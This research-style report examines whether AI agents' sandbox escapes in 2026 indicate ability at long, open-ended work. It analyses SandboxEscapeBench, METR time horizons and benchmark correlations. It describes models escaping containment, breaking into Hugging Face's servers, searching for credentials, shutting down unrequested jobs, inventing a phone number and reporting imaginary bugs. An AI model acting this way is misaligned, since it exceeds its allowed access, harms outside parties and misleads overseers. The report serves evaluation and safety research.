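# Sandbox escape and open-ended autonomous work: whether one AI capability can stand in for the other

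## What counts as escaping a sandbox and what counts as open-ended work

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can act over many steps instead of answering once like a chatbot. Because an agent's actions can do damage, developers usually confine it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from reaching other systems. In 2026, agents from leading laboratories escaped their sandboxes, and the press covered the incidents widely. That year, researchers also gave agents long, loosely specified jobs, such as publishing an app or writing a research paper, with mixed results. People disagree about whether the escapes are evidence of how well agents can do such jobs, partly because they use the terms "sandbox escape" and "open-ended work" loosely.

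### Agents and their sandboxes

AI researchers traditionally used "agent" for anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, a definition that, as *AI Agents That Matter* notes, would include a thermostat. In the current, narrower sense, an agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, for instance to open a file or run a program. A surrounding program, called a harness or scaffold, carries out the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who tests an agent tests the harness and the model together, so the result reflects both.

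Testers cannot predict which tools a model will need or how well it will use them, so they usually take a precaution that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. The agent's commands run inside a sandbox, while the model and the program that manages the test stay outside and send the commands in. In this setup, an "escape" means that the agent's commands reach beyond the sandbox, not that the trained model leaves its servers.

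AISI classifies isolation along separate axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation protects the machine running the sandbox, and network isolation controls contact with outside systems, including the internet. A sandbox can be strict on one axis and loose on another. OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 had limited network access so that models could install software. In *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that the environment was therefore not completely cut off. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave their agents an internet connection because they wanted to test only the boundary with the host.

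A sandbox doesn't protect against a persuasive message to the person who reads the agent's output, and Marchand and colleagues excluded such messages from their tests partly for that reason. It also doesn't affect what the model is willing to try, and developers often deliberately make models more willing in security tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced its models' cyber safeguards inside the July test environment, as other companies do, to measure what the models could do without them. The sandbox then provides most of the protection. An agent also starts inside the system with permission to run code, an advantage that a human intruder has to earn.

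### Four events under one word

A sandbox escape occurs when an agent reaches a system or network that its sandbox was meant to keep it out of. People use the term for at least four different events.

The most modest kind of escape is from a container to its host. A container is a lightweight sandbox that shares the core of the operating system with the host, the machine it runs on. In SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks built by Marchand and colleagues, an agent succeeds when it reads one file on the host. That host is a simulated computer inside a further layer of isolation, so a successful escape in the test doesn't affect any real system.

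An agent may also escape by reaching the internet from an environment that should not allow it. Claude Mythos Preview did this in April 2026, after Anthropic had instructed it to break out. It then emailed a researcher, which it was not supposed to be able to do.

Entering another organisation's systems is different because the people affected never agreed to a test. Several of the events happened in sequence in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) describes how the models crossed OpenAI's internal systems, gained internet access and took information from Hugging Face that helped them "solve" the exercise OpenAI had set.

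Last, a model might copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to machines its developer does not control. This is probably what many people picture when they read that an AI has escaped, but Gold's account of the July incident does not mention it. A model would need access to the servers that hold the weights and enough hardware to run them, and escaping a container provides neither. Escaping a container and copying weights are still connected. Marchand and colleagues cite threat models from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, in which a model must compromise infrastructure before it can replicate on its own.

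These four differ in what the agent reached. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines by cause. He puts the Hugging Face case under exploitation of the containment, a set of Anthropic incidents under misconfigured evaluations, and one further story under controlled studies. This report needs both classifications because an agent that gets through a boundary somebody forgot to close has reached the internet, as has one that defeats a working barrier, but getting through an open boundary is very weak evidence of skill at breaking out.

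### What makes work open-ended

An open-ended task is a long task with a loosely specified goal, whose success takes judgement to assess. We can check whether a task fits this definition by looking at four features.

The simplest difference between the two is length, if it is measured by the time a skilled person would need. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench would take an experienced security professional one to two hours. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) considers work that would take a person days or weeks. It defines an open-world evaluation as a trial of an agent on one or a few long real-world tasks, which the researchers judge by reading the agent's logs closely.

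Anthropic advises test designers that a good task is one where two experts in the field would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict, which gives a usable check for vagueness. Some work cannot meet that standard, however carefully someone words the instructions. Research is the usual example because success is often unclear at first and researchers have to try hypotheses, backtrack and consider unconventional approaches, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains.

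A task depends on other people when its outcome is partly up to customers, reviewers or colleagues whom the agent does not control. The remaining feature is whether a machine can grade the result. Code can check an exact answer cheaply and consistently, but Anthropic notes that experts may disagree even about whether a research synthesis is comprehensive.

A task can be long without being open-ended. Anthropic's project to have Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run, took weeks of agent time and cost about $20,000. But its central goal was precise, because a compiler either handles a given program or fails on it. Kapoor and colleagues read the project as strong evidence that agents can work for a long time on well-specified tasks, and as weaker evidence that the product meets professional standards. Much of the argument about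 escapes depends on whether one has long work or open-ended work in mind.

The table compares a SandboxEscapeBench task with a job that Kapoor and colleagues gave to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store.

| Feature | Escape task | Publishing an app |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Under 30 minutes for the easiest tasks and an estimated 1–2 hours for the hardest, in expert time | About 45 minutes of agent time to build and submit, then 10 days until Apple's decision |
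| Goal | Read one file on the host; the agent has to find the way out | Publish a simple app, which also means satisfying Apple's policies, forms and review |
| Other people | None; no defenders watch or respond | Apple's reviewers decide; humans handle the steps Apple reserves for them |
| Grading | Exact match with a known string | Published or not, plus close reading of the logs |
| Attempts | Five for each model on each task | One, after two dry runs that stopped before submission |
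| Cost | Often around $1 per attempt | About $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting |

The app job is less open-ended than it may look. Kapoor and colleagues chose a simple app because they were interested in the bureaucracy around it, and a machine could check whether the app appeared in the store. That check would not have measured the quality of the work. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing, and the agent had given Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. Research is more open-ended. AI as Normal Technology describes trials in which agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors graded the answers.

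### How long, how often and how willingly

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. METR estimates time horizons mostly from timed software tasks, and METR (2026) warns that they differ between domains by orders of magnitude, with horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter.

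Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a pass@3 of about 98%, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

Those two percentages describe the same agent, but a different one tends to matter for escapes than for jobs. A single success among many attempts counts as an escape and is enough to make news. Someone who hands over a week's work usually wants the agent to succeed on the first attempt, and again the week after. Kapoor and colleagues make a point about their own method that also applies to escapes: one success under favourable conditions shows that something is feasible but may reveal little about a typical attempt.

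Capability, what a model can do, is also distinct from propensity, how readily it does it. AISI reports that advanced models reliably escaped from sandboxes with common set-up errors "when prompted to do so", which is a finding about capability. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, contrasts SandboxEscapeBench with RedCode, which comes closer to measuring propensity. RedCode uses more than 4,000 test cases to measure whether an agent will run or write code already known to be risky. Across 19 models, agents refused risky operations on the computer more readily than they refused code with subtle faults.

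In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) want policymakers to consider propensity, meaning what a capable model will do when it has a difficult goal and some autonomy, as well as what a malicious person could ask it to do. The July incident is better evidence of propensity than the April one because nobody had told OpenAI's models to break into another company. An uninstructed escape is more alarming than an instructed one of equal difficulty, but the lack of instruction is mostly evidence of how the model behaves, and adds less than it seems to about its general ability. The difference between propensity and ability also makes it hard to infer from incident dates when models became able to escape, since a model that could escape but never tries causes no incident.

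Failures at long work are similarly ambiguous. AI as Normal Technology describes trials in which both research agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, despite encouragement to use it. The researchers concluded that the agents lacked awareness of their resources. However, a tendency to stop early would have led to much the same behaviour, and different training might correct that tendency sooner than it would correct a lack of judgement.

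### Two claims about what an escape reveals

The claim under examination is that a striking escape comes well before broad autonomy and is therefore little evidence of it. AI as Normal Technology comes closest to a published basis for this claim, although it is about research, not escapes. The essay reports that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, but that they failed at two research questions where it was not. A successful escape is easy to verify. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on, so a model can become very good at it without improving as much elsewhere. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the general version of this argument about Mythos Preview, which he called "tuned to particular things".

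The rival claim is that a model able to escape can already do much longer work, since escape is a fairly short task that agents master late. An expert needs an hour or two for the hardest public escape tasks, while agents have worked on software projects for weeks. AISI also found a wide gap between the largest models and smaller ones from the same families. This suggests that escape depends on general ability, though the gap would also appear if developers trained their largest models harder on security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view in his reply to Marcus in *Claude Mythos #3*. He conceded that Mythos Preview did not improve on every test and fell short of general human-level intelligence, but thought it was "substantially closer".

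The two claims are partly compatible. A model could finish week-long programming projects before it managed a difficult escape, as in the rival claim, and still be unable to run a research project, as in the first. The claims conflict over what an observer should expect a model to be able to do on other tasks if it can escape.

The first claim would gain support if a model escaped from well-built sandboxes but failed at open-ended jobs that take a person no longer than the escape would. It would also gain support if models' escape scores bore little relation to their scores on other work. A long delay between the first escapes and the first reliable open-ended work would support only the part about timing, because an escape would still be a useful forecast if the delay were regular. There is weak early evidence of such a delay. Marchand and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 report that its o1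 model, during a hacking exercise, reached protected files through the machine that hosted the test, but the testers' own set-up error had made this possible.

The rival claim would be better supported if the order were reversed, and models completed day-long jobs while still failing at escapes of an hour or two. It would also be better supported if escape scores rose and fell with general ability across models, or if logs recorded a real escape in which the model planned and recovered from errors for days without human help, because that escape would itself be long autonomous work. To support the stronger reading, that an escape is evidence of general autonomy, the day-long jobs would also need to have vague goals and depend on other people.

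## When success at one task is evidence of ability at another

People who take an escape as a sign of general autonomy could mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others. All four are claims about the probability of one thing given another. In the table, E means that a model escapes a particular sandbox within a set number of attempts, and A means that it completes open-ended jobs at a stated success rate.

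| What "stands in for" could mean | As a probability |
|---|---|
| Escape shows autonomy | P(A given E) is high |
| Failure to escape rules autonomy out | P(A given not E) is close to zero |
| The two scores rise together | If one model beats another at escape, the probability that it also beats it at jobs is well above one half |
| Escape gives early warning | P(A within a year, given E now) is well above P(A within a year, given no escape yet) |

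Escaping a sandbox can be weak evidence that a model can do open-ended jobs, even when failing to escape is strong evidence that it can't. Suppose that 20 models out of 100 can do the jobs, and that 18 of those 20 can escape, as can 40 of the other 80. Seeing a model escape then raises the probability that it can do the jobs from 20% to only 31% (18 out of 58), while seeing it fail lowers the probability to about 5% (2 out of 42). If only 4 of the other 80 could escape, seeing an escape would raise the probability to 82% (18 out of 22). How strongly an escape suggests autonomy therefore depends heavily on how often models that can't do the jobs can still escape.

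### Retries and chains

We have good reasons to expect many such models. An escape needs only one success among many attempts, and an agent that has to read a protected file can tell whether it has the file. But open-ended work has to go right at most stages, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

Suppose that each of an agent's attempts to escape has an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the chance of at least one escape is 88%. Suppose also that the agent gets each stage of a job right 90% of the time, and that it must get all 20 stages right to finish. Its chance of finishing is also 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The agent is nine times as likely to succeed at a stage of the job as at an attempt to escape, but someone who saw only whether it escaped and whether it finished the job would think it much better at escaping.

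*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses the chain argument to explain METR's time horizons. Ord found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the success rates roughly as well as METR's own curve. On that assumption, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. Its 80% time horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

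A weakness of this argument is that someone can also retry a whole job. With about a 12% chance each time, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 93% of the time. Retries help less with open-ended work because each attempt takes more resources and somebody has to work out which of the 20 results is any good. Customers and reviewers may also not tolerate 20 attempts. Much of the gap therefore comes from the resources needed to repeat and judge an attempt, and it would shrink if either became much easier.

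### Attempts that resemble each other

METR's data do not fit the assumption that all runs are independent once a task's length is known. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call this assumption "certainly wrong" in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR ran models several times on the same task. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Nguyen and Fithian observed that 83% of these sets of runs were all successes or all failures. If runs were independent, about 60% would be expected.

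An agent that has failed a task once is therefore more likely than average to fail it again, perhaps because it lacks knowledge the task requires. In the extreme case, a 10% success rate could mean that the agent always escapes from one sandbox in ten and never from the other nine. Twenty attempts at the same sandbox would then be no more likely to succeed than one. In the same extreme case for jobs, the agent would get every stage right in nine jobs out of ten. The table also includes an intermediate case, calculated with the beta-binomial distribution that Nguyen and Fithian use for repeated runs. Its correlation of 0.5 is illustrative and doesn't come from their data.

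| How attempts, or stages, relate to each other | At least one escape in 20 attempts | All 20 stages of a job right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 88% | 12% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Always the same outcome | 10% | 90% |

With enough correlation, the job becomes easier than the escape. METR's repeated runs can't show where real agents fall in this table, because they measure how alike whole attempts are, while the last column depends on how alike the stages of a single job are. The runs do suggest that 88% is too high for repeated attempts on one sandbox. An agent that encounters 20 different sandboxes has a better chance of escaping, because it needs only one of them to be weak.

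Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that compares the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in a single run with the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. Averaged over models, the four-run length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. A constant risk of failure would make it four times shorter, so agents repeat their successes more often than Ord's 2025 argument implies.

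The chain calculation also treats every mistake as final. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate per stage rises from 90% to 95%, and it finishes the 20-stage job 36% of the time. If it repairs nine out of ten, it finishes 82% of the time. METR's researchers saw signs of such repair in 2025, when they reviewed about 60 failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Newer models adapted to mistakes more readily than older ones, which had repeated actions that did not work. However, agents still seemed to struggle when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. Those models are now old, but clear feedback probably still matters, because an agent can only repair a mistake that it notices. It usually gets an error message when a command fails, but not when it chooses a bad research question.

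By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis, which fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk of failure change during a task. The curve's extra parameter, k, is 1 if the risk is constant and lower if the risk falls. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. For a task ten times as long as the 50% time horizon, a constant risk implies a success rate of 0.1%, a k of 0.6 implies about 6%, and a k of 0.37 implies about 20%. This makes agents more likely to complete long tasks than the 2025 argument suggested, but they still fall behind people as tasks get longer.

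Zhao proves that the falling risk does not establish that agents recover from their mistakes. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if the risk within each task were constant or rising. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao then uses the repeated runs to estimate how risk changes within tasks. For five frontier models in METR's older dataset, he finds evidence against a constant or falling average risk, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the newer dataset, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The success rates at each task length hold whatever the explanation, but nobody has yet shown that agents achieve them by correcting their mistakes.

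### Training on what a machine can grade

Even if escapes and jobs needed the same skills, developers might find it easier to train a model for escapes. Toner explains in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, works best where a program can recognise those outcomes. The method is well suited to mathematics, programming and escapes, but not to business strategy, because it may take years to find out whether a strategy worked. Testing and training also overlap. Kapoor and colleagues note that leading platforms for running agent benchmarks, such as Harbor, are also platforms for reinforcement learning.

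This is a plausible reason for models to be better at escape than at autonomous work, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest that training on verifiable rewards may make a model's abilities more uneven, but they did not test this. The argument also depends on open-ended work staying hard to grade. If developers could break it into exercises that a program can check, the same kind of training would start to narrow the gap.

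### Shared skills and a general factor

The case for using sandbox escape as a proxy starts with the skills it shares with other work. *PACE* (2026) sorts what agents need into 11 categories, including planning, code generation, tool calling and error recovery. Cheaper tests measure many of the same skills, so the paper argues that they can in principle predict performance on agent tasks. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox has to use tools, often write code, and recover when something fails. An agent that publishes an app has to do all of this too, but it also has to satisfy other people, which escape does not test.

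Benchmark scores provide statistical evidence of shared ability. Researchers build a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then find the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. This sum is called the first principal component. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, it would not capture very much. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it captures about half of the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

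In newer studies, a single dimension accounts for a larger share of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed July 2026 scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first component captured 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Both papers use data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so the second result is only partly independent support for the first.

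Zhu's data are the most relevant here because four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. These four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other, and the average rank correlation across all 12 was 0.79. If escape scores and job scores were as closely related and roughly normally distributed, then of two models, the one better at escape would also be better at jobs about four times in five. That would be respectable support for the claim that the two scores rise together. But none of the 12 benchmarks measures escape or involves weeks of loosely specified work.

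Some of the correlation also arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns, in a separate analysis of benchmark correlations, that models released far apart will therefore rank similarly on almost any benchmark. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the leading factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell by 14.9 points from 74.5%, which still left a substantial general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, instead compared models released within the same period. The first component's share of the variation on four benchmarks was 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% for models released after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The drop would be important if it meant that general ability was splitting up, but the later group contains only four models.

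Models can also have a lot of specialised skill alongside a general factor. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 openly available models and settled on a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Zhu tested whether one number is enough by hiding each work-like benchmark in turn and predicting its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. Three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one, but the result reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees. The work-like benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. On this evidence, a general score is a good first guess about a model's ability at work, but it leaves some error that a better description of the model could reduce.

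It is harder to say why the general factor exists. Epoch AI's post on the general factor describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but an escape would be evidence of different things. In the deep world, a model that escaped without special training would probably have improved at many other tasks too. In the contingent world, the escape would mainly reflect what its developer had chosen to work on.

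Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second component, which is of borderline statistical significance. Claude models, which are relatively strong at agent tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, scored high on it. This pattern fits Anthropic's known priorities. Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark, absent from training, follow the general factor. Escape tests might work for this, but only if developers disclosed how many security exercises their models had trained on.

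### Uneven profiles

Critics of the proxy reply that a model's abilities are too uneven for success at one task to reveal much about its ability at another. According to One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" in 2023 to describe AI that does some work extremely well and other work badly, in ways that don't match people's sense of what is difficult.

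Toner gives an example from a project that asked several models to sell merchandise online. Google's Gemini made some sales and wrote a blog post about the experience, complaining of technical bugs. Nearly all of them were imaginary, because Gemini had been clicking in the wrong places. Besides ease of grading, Toner gives reasons for this unevenness that bear directly on escapes and jobs. One is that tasks differ in whether a model can take in their context as text. She describes a colleague who manages research grants through several awkward university websites and partly outdated guidance, and who has to know whom to ask for an exception. Much of what an agent needs for an escape is in readable files and command outputs. Tasks also differ in whether anyone is trying to make the model fail. An agent that deals with the public may meet people who want to trick it, while in a typical sandbox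 test nobody is working against the agent.

Morris and colleagues propose measuring the unevenness of a model's abilities by expressing its score on each task as standard deviations above or below the human average, then calculating how widely those scores are spread. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above human experts in mathematics and 1.02 below the human average in visual reasoning. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average in both, and the spread fell from 1.50 to 0.91. These figures show that a newer model can be less uneven, but two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, and the authors offer the figures only to illustrate the method.

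The general factor and unevenness are compatible findings, because the first describes how models compare with each other and the second describes how one model's abilities compare with a person's. Each new model could improve at both escape and open-ended work, giving a high correlation between the two scores, while still being much better at escape. An escape would then be poor evidence that a model could do open-ended work.

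### The barrier matters as much as the model

An escape is a relation between a model and a barrier. Item-response theory, the branch of statistics that Nguyen and Fithian apply to METR's data, makes this precise. If p is the probability that a model succeeds at a task, then in a simple version

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × d

where a is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the task, and b is a positive constant. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the result. If a exceeds b × d by 3, the model succeeds 95% of the time, and if it falls short by 3, the same model succeeds 5% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian do not discuss sandboxes, but a barrier fits naturally in the place of the task.

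An escape is evidence of ability only to the extent that the barrier was hard to get through, and in some of the 2026 incidents the barrier was open by mistake. A failed escape is just as hard to interpret, since a very good sandbox could stop a model that does open-ended jobs well. Escape rates can also change when engineers repair a sandbox, even if the model stays the same. To track a model's ability by its escapes, researchers have to keep the barriers fixed, or at least know how hard each one is to get through. Scores on open-ended jobs also depend on difficulty, so comparing them with escape rates requires a measure of difficulty that works for both.

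The time an expert needs is an obvious but rough measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's software tasks for AI and found that it hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Improving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than improving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. If escape tasks behave similarly, a model that moves from very short ones to half-hour ones has made less progress than one would infer from the times.

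### First steps and early warnings

Even if an escape is poor evidence of what a model can do today, it might still be a sign of what is coming. The classic objection to this kind of forecast is the "first-step fallacy", which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus discussed in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). He took the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had criticised the optimism of AI researchers in the 1960s. Dreyfus argued that early success is not a valid basis for predicting final success, just as climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. There may be an obstacle that nobody has noticed, which for early AI was common-sense knowledge.

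In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four fallacies, the first of which is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She observed that people who see a machine do something amazing in one area tend to assume that the field has moved closer to general AI. One of her examples was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

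Deep Blue could only play chess, but an agent that escapes a sandbox is usually running on a model that also writes software and answers questions about law. Researchers can test the same model on other work, so they don't need to assume a continuum. They also have scales such as METR's time horizon, on which progress has been rapid for years. Dreyfus's side can fairly answer that those scales consist mostly of well-specified software tasks. If the next obstacle were the judgement that open-ended work requires, a software scale might not show it.

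The charge of fallacy applies most strongly to people who infer the last step from the first, and much less to modest forecasts about the next step. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a capability possible only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread, so a single demonstration can give useful warning. But that forecast is about the same capability. By this reasoning, one escape is a warning of more frequent escapes, and a forecast about research projects needs a further argument.

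Ord's 2025 essay suggests how long even the same-task delay might be. If the risk of failure is constant and time horizons double every seven months, an agent's 90% horizon would reach a given length about two years after its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about four years after. Faster doubling shortens these delays in proportion. A falling risk of failure, as in Ord's revised view, lengthens the delay for high reliability. No similar calculation exists for the delay between escapes and open-ended jobs. Estimating that delay would require many separate cases in which one followed the other, but there are only a few leading developers, and their models have all been improving at once.

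### Escapes as a sign of lost control

Some people worry about escapes for reasons that don't depend on any of the four meanings. Verma and Tkeshelashvili, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology in April 2026, treat Mythos Preview's behaviour as indicators of loss-of-control risk. Their method comes from intelligence analysis, where analysts watch for agreed warning signs. They match behaviour that Anthropic reported, such as searching for credentials or shutting down more jobs than a user had asked, to categories such as "unauthorized resource acquisition" and "goal misgeneralization". They mention the escape in their text but don't give it its own row in the table of indicators.

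A model can do all of this without being good at a week of open-ended work. One that would do badly on a research project can still shut down the wrong jobs. The relevant quantity here is the probability that an escape leads to harm, and even a low probability could justify strong precautions if the harm were serious. Verma and Tkeshelashvili do not estimate that probability, and Anthropic says that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model. Under Verma and Tkeshelashvili's approach, an escape deserves attention even when the agent only passed through an open boundary, because its developer has lost track of where it can act.

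## Controlled tests of sandbox escape

Researchers can compare models by their escapes only if every model faces the same barriers. SandboxEscapeBench provides 18 such barriers. Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and AISI, presented it at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. AISI has also run longer tests in which getting through one barrier is only a small part of the work.

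### Eighteen planted weaknesses

Each task in SandboxEscapeBench contains a known weakness that the researchers planted, so the agent never has to discover a new kind. Four of the weaknesses are in software that manages groups of containers, eight are in software that runs single containers, and six are in the core of the operating system. The researchers wrote a solution for every task to confirm that it could be solved. The agent's instructions state the goal, give the location of the protected file and present the exercise as authorised security research, but they don't reveal the weakness. The agent faces no defenders, so it has no need for stealth.

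While the researchers were building the tasks, models found four unplanned ways out of the sandbox. The researchers closed them, then checked the logs of successful attempts for others. AISI also keeps a private set of tasks. This is sensible because every successful escape in the first public results used a documented weakness, which may have been described in the model's training data.

One security professional rated the difficulty of the 18 tasks from 1 to 5 and estimated how long a specialist would need for each. The estimates ranged from under 10 minutes to one to two hours. Two other experts later rated the tasks independently. Each pair of raters agreed exactly on 9 to 11 tasks, and no two ratings of the same task differed by more than two points.

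The expert's time estimates are a poor guide to which tasks are hard for models. GPT-5 succeeded in nine of its ten attempts at two tasks estimated to take one to two hours, but it failed every attempt at five tasks estimated to take about an hour or less.

### The first results

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, usually with five attempts per task. They limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both succeeded in every attempt at levels 1 and 2, 40% of attempts at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, succeeded in 18% of its attempts, and GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published, in 16%.

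Retrying hardly helped GPT-5. On 17 of the 18 tasks, its five attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so the share of tasks it solved at least once (9 of 18) was about the same as its success rate per attempt. Repeated attempts at the same sandbox were therefore far from independent. Five attempts are too few to rule out occasional success on the other nine tasks, but the result is evidence against the idea that a model can escape from almost any sandbox if it tries a few times.

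In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness each sandbox had, to separate finding a weakness from using it. Both models did much better with this hint when they had fewer than 100,000 tokens, so finding the weakness had probably been the main obstacle early on. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 had learned useful things about its environment while searching for the weakness, though they didn't test this explanation.

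### Solving every task at least once

Soon after publishing these results, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts, a pass@5 of 100%. It failed 14 of its 90 attempts, so its success rate per attempt was 84%.

On one level-4 task, Mythos Preview succeeded once in five attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five attempts about a third of the time, so the perfect score was partly luck.

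The paper compares this 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, which seems inconsistent with the 49% above. The 56% is almost certainly the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, 10 of 18. A fuller table in the paper also gives Opus 4.5 a success rate of 52% per attempt. That table includes two successes on a level-5 task that the first results left out, and it counts fewer attempts overall. The table below uses the fuller figures, and its last column counts the tasks with at least one recorded success.

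| Model | Token limit | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% | 10 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% | 14 of 18 |
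| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 93% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% | 18 of 18 |

Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the success rate per attempt rose from 52% to 84%, and the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 56% to 100%. Neither increase measures improvement in the model alone, because Mythos Preview could use 40 times as many tokens. In the first tests, each doubling of the tokens added a roughly constant amount to the success rate, and 40 times as many is more than five doublings. Opus 4.5 might well have gained from a higher limit, since in its failed attempts it was still working when it ran out of tokens. The four newer models all had the same limit, so the gap between Mythos Preview and the other three is better evidence of a difference in ability.

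Under the higher limit, agents also failed in a way the first tests had not shown, by crashing their own sandbox, after which they could do nothing more. Crashes accounted for all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and between 47% and 65% of the other three models' failures. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because, in a real system, it would attract attention and stop the agent.

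A reader interested only in whether Mythos Preview could work out how to escape might reasonably put its ability closer to 100%. The stricter count is more useful for judging how an agent would do at long work, because an agent that destroys its own workspace can't repair the mistake. In the benchmark, the next attempt starts in a fresh sandbox, but a company may not have a spare copy of the system the agent broke.

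### Refusing, stopping early and claiming success

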